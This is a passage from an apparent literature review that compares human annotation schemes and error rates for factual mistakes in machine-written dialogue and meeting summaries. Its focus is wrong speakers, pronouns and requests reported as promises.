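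Annotators labelled errors in summaries of 100 chats from SAMSum's test set. Among the summaries from the smaller version of BART, 22% contained wrong references, 20% contained incorrect reasoning, 34% lacked information and 26% had too much. With three versions that added coreference information, 12% to 14% of summaries contained wrong references and 9% to 16% contained incorrect reasoning.

The best of the three works as follows. A separate program first sorts the mentions in the chat into clusters, one for each person or thing. The summariser represents every word as a list of numbers, h, and the method replaces it with

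h′ = λh + (1 − λ)a

where a is the average over all mentions in the word's cluster and λ is about 0.7. The "I" in one of Payton's messages thus takes on some of what the model has stored for "Payton". The clustering program had learned from documents and coped badly with chats. It sometimes failed, for instance, to connect the name at the start of a message with anyone mentioned in it. Liu and colleagues repaired its output with rules that removed about 19% of the wrong assignments.

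The remaining mistakes can carry over into the summary. In one chat, Ann congratulates Sue and Julie, and Julie replies "That's so cute of you, my girl" (typing error corrected). The program put "you" and "my girl" into Julie's own cluster, and the summary then had Ann and Julie congratulating Sue.

Another of their examples suggests that they judged some summaries leniently. Ivan wants Eric to come to his brother's wedding. Eric doubts that his parents would let him, Ivan offers to "take care of" them, meaning that he will talk to them, and Eric agrees to come. Plain BART wrote that Ivan would come to Eric's wedding. The improved model got the wedding right but added that Eric can't take care of his parents. Liu and colleagues present this second summary as correct, though it omits Ivan's promise and gives Eric a problem he never mentioned. If they applied the same standard to the 100 chats,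 their error rates are somewhat too low.

### CONFIT's eight types

Tang and colleagues also label missing and redundant information, but they divide the remaining errors more finely. Their wrong-reference error covers a pronoun that refers to the wrong person or to nobody, and one person's name used in place of another's. Naming the wrong thing, such as a spoon instead of a glass, is an object error. Because the scheme separates people from things, which FRANK does not, its wrong-reference rate is a fair estimate of speaker and pronoun errors combined.

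Negation, tense and modality each have a category too. The tense and modality categories come close to describing commitment errors, although their definitions don't mention promises. A summary that says "The children went to the library" when they have yet to go makes the same mistake as "Tom has sent the budget". One that says "School is cancelled today" when it only may be cancelled presents a possibility as a fact.

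Tang and colleagues developed the scheme from a pilot study in which they labelled four models' summaries of 19 SAMSum chats. About 45% of the errors were missing information or wrong references. For the main study they used BART, Pegasus and T5, language models from around 2020, which they trained further on each corpus. Seven volunteers, six of them authors of the paper, read each dialogue with its reference summary and the machine summaries. They marked which error types occurred and scored faithfulness from 1 to 10. Because authors might favour their own method, the spreadsheets hid the models' names and listed each dialogue's summaries in random order.

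The table gives the share of summaries with each error, before any remedy. The examples are the paper's.

| Error type | Example of a faulty summary | 100 SAMSum chats: BART / Pegasus / T5 | 20 AMI meetings: BART / Pegasus / T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Ms Blair is going for coffee, with no mention of who invited her | 55% / 56% / 63% | 90% / 80% / 80% |
| Redundant information | An extra sentence about which syllable of a plant's name to stress | 12% / 7% / 7% | 10% / 60% / 0% |
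| Circumstance | The USA dates from 1767 (it should be 1776) | 14% / 16% / 8% | 35% / 30% / 40% |
| Wrong reference | Darlene asked Mohit about the test (Mohit asked her) | 37% / 25% / 46% | 35% / 35% / 50% |
| Negation | Justin does not like books (he does) | 4% / 7% / 1% | 20% / 5% / 25% |
| Object | Tara raised her spoon (it was her glass) | 10% / 4% / 2% | 45% / 45% / 55% |
| Tense | The children went to the library (they will go) | 2% / 3% / 2% | 10% / 0% / 10% |
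| Modality | School is cancelled today (it may be) | 6% / 3% / 5% | 10% / 5% / 20% |

Wrong references are by far the most common factual error on SAMSum, and a single word can cause one. In one chat, somebody has crashed into a red Honda just like Mike's. T5 wrote "his red Honda", so a reader would wrongly think that Mike's own car is damaged.

### What 20 meetings can show

Among these early studies, only the AMI figures come from summaries of whole meetings, and they cover just 20 meetings per model. Wrong references appear about as often as in chats, while negation errors look much more frequent for BART and T5. These rates are imprecise because one summary moves them by five points, so T5's 25% for negation represents five summaries and Pegasus's 5% represents one.

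These samples are too small to give precise error rates. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a count. For negation errors in meetings, the interval is about 11% to 47% for T5, with five faulty summaries in 20, and about 1% to 24% for Pegasus, with one in 20. The ranges overlap, so the data can't establish that Pegasus handles negation in meetings better than T5. For BART's 35% rate of wrong references, the interval is 18% to 57%. T5's increase from one faulty summary in 100 chats to five in 20 meetings is unlikely to be due to chance, but Pegasus shows no such increase.

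The two corpora also differ in summary length. According to Tang and colleagues, the human-written reference summaries average 23 words on SAMSum and 322 on AMI. If the models' summaries differed in the same way, a meeting summary had about 14 times as many words in which to make a mistake. Similar wrong-reference rates for chats and meetings could then mean that a far smaller share of the statements about meetings was wrong. However, annotators marked only whether an error type occurred in a summary, so a summary with one wrong name counts the same as one with six. The models may also have named fewer people when they summarised meetings.

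Tang and colleagues then tried to reduce these errors through training. They trained each model to tell good summaries from corrupted ones, such as summaries with nouns swapped. They also trained it to recognise whether two words came from the same speaker, which it must do to work out who "I" refers to. On SAMSum, T5's wrong references fell from 46% to 13%, and BART's from 37% to 17%. On AMI, T5's stayed at 50%, while BART's and Pegasus's each fell from 35% to 30%, a difference of one summary. Tang and colleagues suggest that the small sample may explain the uneven results on AMI. Another possibility is that training that helps with two people in a dozen messages isn't enough for four people in a long meeting.

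### Subjects, pronouns and unconfirmed plans

Wang and colleagues judged summaries against the chats, not the reference summaries. They also objected that CONFIT counts missing and redundant information, which they said are not really factual errors. Their own scheme covers only factual errors, with five named types and a category for the rest.

They illustrate the types by altering one summary. In a SAMSum chat, Fiona asks Jonathan what to get her father, who likes war films, for his 50th birthday, and Jonathan suggests paintball. The correct summary begins "Fiona doesn't know what she should give to her dad". Replacing "Fiona" with "Jonathan" makes a subject-object error, and replacing "she" with "he" makes a pronoun error. Saying that the father hates military things is a negation error. Changing the birthday gift to a Christmas gift is an error of particulars, and inventing an event,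 such as Jonathan inviting Fiona to see a military film, is a hallucination error.

This scheme therefore separates wrong names from wrong pronouns, whereas CONFIT groups them together. The distinction helps to find causes, because a wrong name suggests that the system failed to track who did something, while a wrong pronoun may just be clumsy writing about the right person.

The definition of a negation error is unusually broad. It applies when the dialogue contains contradictory or unconfirmed events and the summary draws the wrong conclusion from them. That covers a lost "not" but also withdrawn proposals, which matter a good deal in meetings. "Lena will send the budget" could be a negation error, because Tom only suggested her and she declined. None of the other early definitions describes this situation so directly. However, the example annotators saw in the paper's illustration, "hates"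 for "likes", is a simple reversal, so we can't assume they used the category for unconfirmed plans.

One human reference summary that Wang and colleagues present as correct turns a request into a promise. Freddie is chatting with his grandmother Winnie, whose last message includes "Tell mummy to ring me". The chat ends there, without Freddie agreeing, but the reference states that he will ask his mother to call. The error is harmless in a family chat, but the equivalent in a meeting would be an action item that its owner never accepted.

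To count errors, Wang and colleagues took the 150 SAMSum chats whose references they had checked and added summaries by four systems, for 750 summaries in all. Thirty people took part in the annotation. Two annotators labelled each summary, and a third settled any disagreement over whether it contained an error. Between 36% and 50% of each system's summaries contained errors. Subject-object errors and errors of particulars were the most frequent, which they attributed to information in dialogue being spread over many speakers and turns. For example, a system may detect that one person helped another but fail to identify who helped whom.

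BART had the lowest error rate of the four systems. The other three were versions of BART with extra features for dialogue, and their error rates were around 10 points higher. They still did better on ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. One of the three was the coreference-aware approach of Liu and colleagues, who had reported that it made fewer wrong references than BART. The two studies used different samples and categories, and Liu and colleagues may have compared their method with a smaller BART, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But the second study is a reason to doubt that the coreference information helped much overall.

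### Marking the faulty words

A label on a whole summary doesn't show where the mistake is. *Annotating and Detecting Fine-grained Factual Errors for Dialogue Summarization* (Zhu, Qi and Lau, 2023) introduces *DiaSumFact*, a dataset in which annotators judged each summary sentence separately and marked the faulty words.

The categories are adapted from FRANK. Entity, predicate, circumstance, coreference and link errors remain, while grammatical errors are now part of a catch-all category. Out-of-article errors are no longer a separate type. Instead, each entity, predicate or circumstance error is also classed as intrinsic if the faulty words occur in the dialogue, or extrinsic if they don't.

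In the example for annotators, Lucas is waiting at an airport for Vanessa, whose flight has fallen through. He calls the airport and tells her about another flight, and she says she'll book it. "Vanessa is waiting at the airport" is an intrinsic entity error, because Vanessa is in the chat but Lucas is the one waiting. "Lucas has emailed the airport" is an extrinsic predicate error, because nobody mentioned an email. A summary in which Vanessa books the flight because students are returning from their holidays has a link error, since the students' return is the reason the other flights are full.

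*DiaSumFact* has no separate label for negation or for a refusal summarised as an acceptance. If the latter fits any category, it is predicate errors. In the chat that opens the paper, Marshall can't afford to go out, Lilly offers to pay, and Marshall replies that he wouldn't let a woman pay for him. The faulty summary says he accepts. In a meeting summary, the same kind of mistake would give someone a task they had refused.

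Zhu and colleagues took 60 dialogues from SAMSum and 60 from QMSum. Five systems summarised the SAMSum chats and three answered QMSum's questions, which produced 475 summaries with 1,340 usable sentences. A trial with crowd workers gave no meaningful results, so the researchers recruited 12 students, nine of them doctoral students in language processing. The two students in each pair labelled the same dialogues separately, then met with one of the researchers to resolve their differences.

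They found errors in 33.3% of the sentences on SAMSum and 41.9% on QMSum. These per-sentence rates understate the share of summaries that contain an error. BART, for example, had errors in 24% of its sentences on SAMSum, where a summary averages 2.6 sentences. If errors fell on sentences independently, about half of its summaries would contain one. GPT-3 had the highest error rate, 58.7%. This was one of the smaller GPT-3 models, which the researchers had trained further on SAMSum in 2022, so the figure does not indicate how later models in the series would perform.

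Of 555 labelled errors, 256 were entity errors, 106 were predicate errors and 62 were coreference errors. The rest were errors of circumstance (48), links (41) and other kinds (42). Entity errors made up nearly half, but this category, like FRANK's, mixes people with things.

One entity error from QMSum concerns who held a view. The summary reads, in part, "The team agreed to have wood for the bottom and plastic for the base", and the faulty words are "The team". Zhu and colleagues also built a program that tries out replacements for suspicious words, and it chose "industrial designer" here. The summary had probably turned one participant's idea into a group decision. That is both a speaker error and a commitment error, but the dataset gives it the same label it would give a mistake about the material.

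Coreference and link errors made up 24.0% of the errors on QMSum and 11.3% on SAMSum. Zhu and colleagues attribute the higher share on QMSum to its longer sentences, which involve more causes and consequences, and to the models copying long passages of the transcript, pronouns included. When a summary repeats "then I'll send it", the reader has to guess who "I" is.

The QMSum results come from short excerpts and are not evidence about whole meetings. The researchers chose only questions whose relevant passages were short and gave the models only those passages, so the models never had to search a whole meeting for the reply to a request. The excerpts average 16 turns, compared with 12 for the SAMSum chats.

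### Writing out the correction

In *Reference Matters*, Gao, Wan and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to repair the errors as well as label them. They wanted to train and test programs that correct summaries, so they needed to know what a correct version of each summary would look like. A human-written reference summary wouldn't show this, because it may be completely different from the summary being corrected. They told annotators to change as few words as possible and to prefer replacing words to deleting them.

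Four systems each summarised 500 dialogues from SAMSum and 500 from DialogSum, both collections of short everyday conversations. The resulting 4,000 summaries are the largest set in this group of studies. Seven students annotated them using FRANK's categories, after a trial on ten dialogues. The students divided the dialogues among themselves, so only one student judged each summary. The researchers checked samples, but each summary still received less scrutiny than in *DiaSumFact*.

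Errors appeared in 39.65% of the SAMSum summaries and 43.65% of those from DialogSum, and entity and predicate errors were the most common types. Plain BART again did best, with error rates of 26.0% and 31.2%. Chen and Yang's BART-based system, which uses the structure of conversations, had error rates of 37.0% on SAMSum and 58.0% on DialogSum. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that features designed for dialogue had not made summaries more accurate.

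BART's 26.0% is surprisingly lower than the 37% that Tang and colleagues had reported for its wrong references alone, also on SAMSum. The two groups sampled different chats, may have used different versions of BART, and judged its output differently, so no single figure can be taken as the rate at which BART confused one person with another.

The written corrections allow a check that labels do not, because anyone can compare them with the chat. Three of the examples that Gao and colleagues gave their annotators make the point:

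| What the chat contains | Faulty summary | Correction in the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Ola is running late and should be free by 8. Kurt says "call me" | Kurt will call Ola by 8 | Ola will call Kurt |
| Dave asks Sam whether Nicky is still at Sam's place, as her phone is off. Sam says she has just left | Nicky left her phone at Dave's place | Nicky has just left Dave's place |
| Lenny asks Bob which trousers to buy and settles on the first or third pair | Lenny will buy the trousers for Bob | Lenny will buy the trousers |

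The third correction is sound. The first gets the direction of the call right, but Ola hasn't agreed to make it, so the correction again turns a request into a promise. The second removes the phone but leaves a wrong reference. Dave is addressing Sam when he writes "your place", so Nicky has left Sam's home. This mistake appears in the material that taught annotators how to make corrections. One example need not reflect the other 4,000 items, but it suggests that a careful reader can easily fix the obvious error and miss "your".

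Gao and colleagues found that people had trouble deciding exactly where an error begins and ends. They therefore wrote a program that compares each summary with its correction, picks out the changes and classifies them by grammar. A change from "Laura" to "Paul" is an object error within the entity category, and one from "her" to "Ann" is a coreference error. The program also splits predicate errors into negation ("will" to "won't"), tense ("is" to "was"), modality ("is" to "may be") and any other wrong verb. It thus automates the distinctions that CONFIT makes by hand.

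The program applies its rules consistently, which human annotators can't guarantee. But its label depends on how the summary and its correction are worded. If the summary is "Lena will get the figures and she will send the budget", replacing "she" with "Tom" should yield a coreference error. If the summary repeated "Lena" instead of using "she", the same replacement would yield an entity error, although both versions mislead the reader in the same way. A human annotator using FRANK's definitions would have to make the same distinction.

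The finer labels showed that no program in the main comparison of correction methods on SAMSum successfully repaired a negation or modality error, although the programs repaired a few errors in names, verbs, pronouns and numbers. Negation and modality errors were rare in the test summaries, so the result is weak evidence about how hard they are to correct. Gao and colleagues also caution that their conclusions may not hold for long dialogues.

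## Which error types were added when language models wrote the summaries?

The early studies mostly examined fine-tuned systems, which researchers had trained further on thousands of dialogues paired with human-written summaries. From about 2023, people increasingly gave a general language model the dialogue and asked for a summary. These models wrote more fluently and drew more conclusions of their own, so some of their mistakes did not fit the old categories. Four research groups had people label these summaries, and each group added or redefined error types. The summarisers all date from before 2025, so the error rates describe older models.

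### Interviews and council meetings

Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues (2024), in *TOFUEVAL*, moved from chats to longer conversations with more people. (The first author is not the Tang of CONFIT.) They used 50 broadcast interviews from MediaSum and 50 council transcripts from MeetingBank, averaging 5.7 and 4.9 speakers respectively. The transcripts were still short, at 800 to 1,200 words each; an average AMI meeting is about six times as long.

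A language model proposed three topics for each transcript. The researchers then asked five models to summarise each topic in under 50 words. One was OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the others were open models, Vicuna-7B and three sizes of WizardLM. This produced 1,479 usable summaries with 3,966 sentences.

Professional linguistic annotators decided whether the transcript stated or implied each summary sentence, and wrote a short explanation of every error. This and some related ratings took an average of 36 minutes per transcript and topic. When two annotators labelled the same material, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.42 for MediaSum and 0.34 for MeetingBank. Many disagreements arose because one annotator had flagged a sentence that was merely incomplete or off topic. The authors therefore reread the explanations and removed the false alarms. This review could only lower the error rates,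 because errors the annotators had missed had no explanations to reread.

Each cell in the table shows the share of sentences with an error, followed by the share of summaries with at least one error.

| Summariser | MediaSum, main topics | MediaSum, marginal topics | MeetingBank, main topics | MeetingBank, marginal topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 8.8% / 22.2% | 13.6% / 27.2% | 4.4% / 10.9% | 9.4% / 19.8% |
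| WizardLM-30B | 14.6% / 35.9% | 27.2% / 48.2% | 13.7% / 31.5% | 26.2% / 44.8% |
| WizardLM-13B | 17.4% / 35.9% | 27.2% / 44.4% | 15.8% / 41.3% | 25.4% / 46.8% |
| WizardLM-7B | 29.1% / 49.6% | 36.4% / 54.8% | 21.3% / 35.6% | 42.4% / 49.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 19.6% / 42.7% | 35.8% / 55.4% | 17.6% / 33.0% | 36.8% / 58.0% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo did best throughout. On the main topics of council meetings, it got 4.4% of sentences wrong, compared with 13.7% to 21.3% for the open models, but roughly a dozen of its 110 summaries there still contained an error.

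On the same topics, the larger WizardLM-13B got fewer sentences wrong than WizardLM-7B, but more of its summaries contained an error. A likely reason is that its summaries were longer, so each had more chances to include an error. On MeetingBank, they averaged 73 words, compared with 51 for WizardLM-7B.

Every model wrote worse summaries on marginal topics, meaning those the speakers barely discussed. The open models tended to supply the missing content from background knowledge. GPT-3.5-Turbo more often wrote about something else, or occasionally stated that the topic did not come up. Models might make similar errors when asked for the action items of a meeting where none were agreed, although Tang and colleagues did not test this.

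### Opinions told as fact, possibilities told as done

Linguist co-authors sorted the faulty sentences into types, relying mainly on the annotators' explanations. They started from CONFIT's categories, dropped missing and redundant information, and added types that seemed necessary for longer conversations. In their last trial round, their agreement reached a kappa of 0.78, calculated with a version of the measure for more than two annotators.

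| Error type | What is wrong | Example from a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic information | The dialogue does not contain it | President Obama has called for procurement reforms (nobody mentions this) |
| Mis-referencing | A property or event from the dialogue belongs to someone or something else | The current fleet is over budget (its planned replacement is) |
| Opinion stated as fact | A speaker's view appears as plain fact | Airlines have forfeited the right to regulate themselves (a travel expert thinks so) |
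| Reasoning error | A wrong conclusion from what people said | Three carmakers will cut 300,000 jobs (their cuts add up to 100,000) |
| Tense or modality error | Wrong time, degree of completion or certainty | A judge has allowed students to graduate (the ruling could allow it) |
| Contradiction | The opposite of what people said | Experts disagree that airlines can't control the weather (they don't disagree) |
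| Nuanced meaning shift | A close but wrong paraphrase | A trial is set to begin (it will resume) |

Mis-referencing is the category for speaker errors, but it also covers errors about things, as the fleet example shows. CONFIT had kept these separate. A count of mis-referencing errors therefore doesn't distinguish speaker errors from errors about things, which is also a weakness of FRANK's count of entity errors.

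Stating an opinion as fact is also an attribution error, because the summary credits the view to nobody. The early schemes had no name for this kind of error. In the example, the expert Terry Trippler was answering a CNN presenter's questions about airline service, but a reader of the summary would not learn that the harsh verdict on the airlines was his.

The tense and modality category merges two of CONFIT's categories and adds aspect, the grammatical difference between "is sending" and "has sent". It covers a summary that says "Tom has sent the budget" when he is still sending it, or "Tom will send the budget" when he only said that he might. Other commitment errors fall into other categories. A promise that loses its "not" in the summary is a contradiction. Tang and colleagues give "make a request" in place of "make a recommendation" as an example of a nuanced meaning shift. The difference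 is considerable in a council, because a request asks somebody to do something.

Ramnath and colleagues found viewpoint distortion in about a fifth of their DIAL-SUMMER summaries. This error type is broader than opinion stated as fact because it also covers what speakers say about their own actions. Viewpoint distortions tended to come at the beginning of summaries. People often open a conversation by explaining why they are asking, and the summary then repeats the explanation as fact.

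### Conclusions that nobody stated

*Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) compared the errors that prompted and fine-tuned models made on the same dialogues. It used chats from SAMSum and DialogSum for which Gao and colleagues or Wang and colleagues had already labelled summaries by BART and similar fine-tuned systems. The researchers prompted GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, a smaller open model, to summarise the same chats. Two linguists with experience as fact-checkers marked the words in each new summary that the chat did not support. Their marks overlapped by about 67%, where 100% means they marked exactly the same words. One of the researchers, also a linguist, then sorted the errors into types.

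About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained an error, slightly lower than the rates Gao and colleagues had reported for BART. Alpaca did worse than BART overall. However, different people had labelled the older summaries under different instructions, so small differences between the rates mean little.

About 38% of the two language models' errors were what Ferracane and colleagues call circumstantial inference, a conclusion that the conversation makes plausible but gives no direct evidence for. In one chat, Greg has to work late and asks Betsy to pick up Johnny from kindergarten. Betsy can't, and reminds him that Tuesdays are his days. GPT-4's summary called Johnny "their son". Nobody in the chat says he is, though two people who divide the kindergarten pickups between them are probably his parents.

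Only 1% of BART's errors were of this type. BART's short summaries kept closer to the words of the chat, but the labelling may also account for part of the gap. The linguist could sort only the BART errors that earlier annotators had marked, and those annotators may not have marked harmless phrases such as "their son".

Whether such an inference is an error depends on what the reader needs. Ferracane and colleagues defend some of these inferences by citing the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers say as much as their listeners need and no more. Greg has no reason to tell Betsy whose son Johnny is, because she already knows, but a summary that adds this fact helps an outsider who doesn't.

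But the summariser is an outsider too. In another of the paper's examples, Peyton asks Cameron to bring a video game, and Cameron answers "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home". In the summary, Peyton is Cameron's daughter. Ferracane and colleagues find this plausible, but from these lines alone Peyton could equally be Cameron's wife or husband. A wrong guess is harmless here, but they point out that it could do harm in a medical conversation, for instance if the summariser concluded from talk of blood sugar that the patient has diabetes.

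For meetings, a sensible test is what somebody would do differently if the inference were wrong. "Lena will send Tom the figures on Thursday" is a circumstantial inference from the budget meeting, where Lena said that she would have the figures on Thursday. She probably does mean to pass them on, but she may expect Tom to fetch them from a shared folder while Tom, relying on the summary, waits for an e-mail. The summary assigns her an action item that she never accepted, so a benchmark for commitments has good reason to count even this plausible inference as an error. The distinction is subtle, because "Tom will send the budget by Friday" also combines two people's turns, but in that case Tom was answering a request that included the deadline.

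Ramnath and colleagues found a related pattern in which Llama 3.3 70B, the model that wrote the DIAL-SUMMER summaries, often ended with a comment on what a speaker had been trying to convey. In one dialogue, an assistant claimed to have pressed "Play" on a playlist and asked whether the person would like to try. The summary added that this implied a misunderstanding about how to share playlists. Ramnath and colleagues call such comments extrinsic context and count them as errors even when the summary presents them as interpretations.

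Two of Ferracane and colleagues' other error types matter for commitments, although the examples come from chats. In the first, language models sometimes summarised a joke or sarcasm as if it were meant literally. Alyssa mocks the singer Fergie's performance of the national anthem, but in the summary she likes it. A meeting summary could likewise list a weary "fine, I'll just rewrite the whole thing tonight" as a task. The second type, logical errors, includes wrong conclusions about what people arranged. Jane asks to meet at 4:30 instead of 5 because she doesn't want to rush, but in one summary she suggests meeting later. Logical errors made up about 17% of the language models' errors and more than half of BART's, although BART's share also included wrong negations and wrong verbs.

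### Misattributed statements

Referential errors made up about the same share of the language models' errors as of BART's. Ferracane and colleagues divided them into coreference errors, in which a pronoun or noun refers to the wrong thing, and misattributions, in which the summary assigns information or a statement to the wrong source. Misattributions accounted for 58% of the language models' referential errors and 5% of BART's.

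The shift towards speaker errors is probably smaller than it looks. BART had already attributed one person's wishes to another, as when it gave Payton's love of reading to Max. Ferracane and colleagues describe the older systems' referential errors as swapped entities and the language models' as more intricate, so they seem to have classed simple name swaps as coreference errors. Their own example of a referential error is subtle. One speaker says "Please call me or send e-mail", and the summary mentions both people and the call but has the other speaker inviting it.

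These are chats between two people, whereas *What's Wrong?* (Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp, 2024) labels summaries of whole meetings from QMSum. Its dataset, QMSum Mistake, has 200 summaries: 124 of AMI meetings, 52 of ICSI meetings and 24 of parliamentary committee meetings. The transcripts average about 9,000 words, and the committee meetings average 34 speakers. At least three of six graduate students labelled each summary, answering yes-or-no questions about each type of error and giving reasons.

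The students looked for nine types of error. Five concern content or relevance to the reader:

- Total omission: the summary leaves out an important topic or point, such as a decision or an action.
- Partial omission: it mentions an important topic without the detail.
- Hallucination: it misrepresents the meeting or adds to it.
- Coreference: it fails to resolve a reference to a participant or thing, attributes a statement to the wrong person, or leaves out a necessary mention.
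- Irrelevance: it includes things that are not central to the meeting.

The other four are repetition, incoherence, faulty language, and a structure that misplaces topics or events. *Is my Meeting Summary Good?* (2024), a later study of automatic evaluation, reuses 170 of the summaries and merges the two kinds of omission into one, which leaves eight error types.

Speaker errors belong under coreference, mixed once more with pronouns and things. The students found coreference errors in 19% of the 200 summaries, compared with hallucinations in 62% and total omissions in 81%. They agreed less on coreference than on most other types, with a score of 0.719 against 0.889 for repetition. (The measure, Krippendorff's alpha, works like kappa but allows for more than two annotators.)

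The 19% comes from a deliberately mixed sample, so it is not a rate for language models. Kirstein and colleagues combined the output of three older fine-tuned systems with that of GPT-3.5 and the small model Phi-3 to include the older systems' cruder mistakes, such as coreference errors, as well as subtler ones. They also included 31 error-free summaries as controls. One of the older systems wrote that the industrial designer "introduced the group as the project manager", and the students marked that summary for coreference.

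A summary can also avoid being marked for coreference errors by naming nobody. Phi-3's summary of one ICSI meeting describes "a debate" about whether transcribers should type in spoken digits or leave it to a program. It doesn't identify who took which side, and refers throughout to "the group" and "they". The students marked omissions and a hallucination in this summary but no coreference error, even though the definition of that error includes missing mentions. A low rate of coreference errors might therefore mean that summaries attribute statements accurately, or that they rarely attribute them to anyone.

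QMSum Mistake has no category for tense, modality or promises. An example that Kirstein and colleagues wrote to explain partial omission shows the kind of error that can be missed as a result. In it, a speaker presents a proposal to raise the marketing budget by 50% in Europe and to review the move after the first quarter. The faulty summary includes the words "The committee agreed to increase the marketing budget". The accompanying explanation lists the missing percentage, region and review, but doesn't mention that nobody in the exchange agrees to anything. This isn't exactly a mistake, since the example only had to illustrate omission, but turning a proposal into a decision is the more serious of the two errors.

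### Errors between turns and errors within them

Ramnath and colleagues put speaker errors in a separate category. They argue that a summary changes a dialogue by rearranging scattered turns into sentences and by replacing each speaker's "I" with a narrator's account. Their scheme therefore has five error types that concern the whole dialogue and five that occur within a single turn.

They illustrate all ten with one conversation. A person asks an assistant to search for a steak and mushroom recipe. The assistant finds a dish with roasted beets and potato salad, the person says it sounds very yummy, and the assistant asks whether they are in the mood for a homemade recipe.

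| Level | Error | How a summary could make it |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Wrong turn sequence | The assistant asks its last question, and the person then replies that it sounds yummy |
| Dialogue | Missed turn | The assistant's last question is missing |
| Dialogue | Speaker misattribution | The assistant found the recipe very yummy |
| Dialogue | Speaker identity bias | The person becomes "she", though nothing reveals their gender |
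| Dialogue | Viewpoint distortion | The assistant began looking up a recipe (it only offered to) |
| Within a turn | Wrong linking | The dish comes with "roasted potato and beet salad" |
| Within a turn | Changed meaning | The person wants steak and tofu |
| Within a turn | Extrinsic conversation | The person also asks for a side of greens |
| Within a turn | Extrinsic context | The person asked "probably because they were hungry" |
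| Within a turn | Missed conversation | The potato salad is missing |

Seven of these types count as hallucinations. The exceptions are viewpoint distortion and the two kinds of missing content. At least one hallucination occurred in 70.3% of the 192 summaries. This is three times the share of faulty summaries that Ferracane and colleagues found for GPT-4, but it doesn't show that Llama 3.3 was three times as unreliable, because the DIAL-SUMMER summaries are fairly long, averaging more than four sentences, and the definitions are strict. Ramnath and colleagues describe their labelling of changed meaning as moderately harsh.

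Hallucinations within a turn appeared in 62% of Llama 3.3's summaries and hallucinations at the dialogue level in 24%. No summary showed identity bias, so the 24% all had a wrong turn sequence, a speaker misattribution or both. Speaker misattributions therefore appeared in at most 24% of summaries, and in fewer if any of the 24% had only a wrong turn sequence. Misattributions mostly occurred in the middle of a summary.

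A wrong turn sequence can change who seems to be to blame. In one conversation, a person asks for fun shows to watch in the morning. The assistant suggests three, including "Last Man Standing", and the person then explains that they meant talk shows. The summary moves this explanation into the opening request, so the assistant appears to have ignored it. Ramnath and colleagues saw many such cases. In an AMI meeting, the same error could make the industrial designer seem to have ignored a requirement that the project manager announced only after the design was finished.

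Order also matters for promises. Tom agrees to send the budget because Lena has just said she can't. If a summary reports his promise first, a reader could think that he made it on his own initiative and that Lena then declined to help.

The scheme is less precise about commitments than about speakers. It has no category for tense or modality. The changed-meaning category covers exaggeration, misread idioms, questions reported as statements and any other altered content, so a summary that made a promise sound firmer would get the same label as one that replaced mushrooms with tofu. Two categories cover missing content, one narrow and one broad. A summary misses a turn if it doesn't acknowledge the turn at all, greetings aside, which happened in 29.7% of summaries. It misses conversation if it drops any detail, which happened in 73.4%. Neither category measures whether a summary left out something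 important, such as the condition attached to a promise.

### What "Human" and "Assistant" leave untested

The DIAL-SUMMER conversations have between 4 and 20 turns, which alternate between a "Human" and an "Assistant". Ramnath and colleagues told Llama 3.3 to write about these two in the active voice, so it had many chances to attribute a remark to the wrong speaker. The summaries therefore test attribution more thoroughly than ones that refer to "the group".

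The test is easy in other respects. Because the person mostly asks and the assistant mostly answers, a model could often guess from a remark's content who made it, even more easily than with AMI's assigned roles. "You" can refer only to the other party. In a meeting, Tom and Lena could each plausibly send the budget, and several colleagues may hold similar views on it. The test can't measure whether a summariser keeps such people apart, identifies who a request was addressed to, or notices when only some participants supported a proposal. The conversations also contain no task that passes from one colleague to another.

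The "Human" and "Assistant" labels can't be wrong either, because they don't depend on the order in which speakers are heard. In the office meetings that Cornell and colleagues had Gemini summarise, speakers were instead numbered in the order they first spoke. If diarisation misses the first person's brief greeting, everyone who speaks before that person is heard again gets a number that is one too low.

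Ramnath and colleagues suggest that the generic labels, along with the quality of the summariser, may also explain why nobody found identity bias. They had noticed the error in an informal look at SAMSum, where speakers have names. When several people are present, the bias can also become a wrong-reference error. If a summary calls Priya "he", for example, a reader may take the pronoun to mean Tom.

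The bad answers that Khairy and colleagues collected provide some evidence on newer models in larger meetings. But a language model labelled the errors, so the count of wrong-speaker errors is only as reliable as that model is at recognising them.

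## Do schemes and annotators agree on the label for the same error?

Error rates from two annotation schemes are comparable only if both schemes give the same mistake the same label, and often they don't. The table shows how the definitions of five schemes apply to the four faulty summaries of the budget meeting. It lists more than one label where a definition is ambiguous.

| Faulty summary | FRANK | CONFIT | Wang and colleagues | TofuEval | DIAL-SUMMER |
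|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lena will send the budget by Friday" | Entity | Wrong reference | Subject-object | Mis-referencing | Speaker misattribution |
| "Lena will get the figures and she will send the budget" | Coreference, or entity | Wrong reference | Pronoun, or subject-object | Mis-referencing | Speaker misattribution |
| "Lena can send the budget herself" | Predicate, or circumstance | Negation, or redundant information | Negation | Contradiction | Changed meaning |
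| "Tom has sent the budget" | Circumstance, or predicate | Tense | Particulars, negation or hallucination | Tense, aspect or modality | Changed meaning, or viewpoint distortion |

### Five names for a wrong speaker

The first summary gets a different label in every column, and each label covers a different range of other mistakes. FRANK's and TofuEval's labels also cover mistakes about things, and CONFIT's covers pronouns. Wang and colleagues' subject-object error includes subjects that the summary adds or drops as well as those it replaces, so it also covers "Tom and Lena will send the budget". Only DIAL-SUMMER has a category limited to speakers, so its annotators would probably have to label "The council will send the budget" as wrong linking, because the council takes no part in the conversation.

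FRANK and Wang and colleagues separate wrong pronouns from wrong names, but the two are hard to tell apart. In the second summary, "she" can only refer to Lena, so the pronoun is grammatically correct. An annotator who assumes it was meant to refer to Tom will label it a coreference error, while one who takes the sentence at face value will label it a wrong subject.

Three of the schemes have an obvious category for the "not" missing from the third summary, though TofuEval's is called "contradiction". FRANK and DIAL-SUMMER have only broader categories for it.

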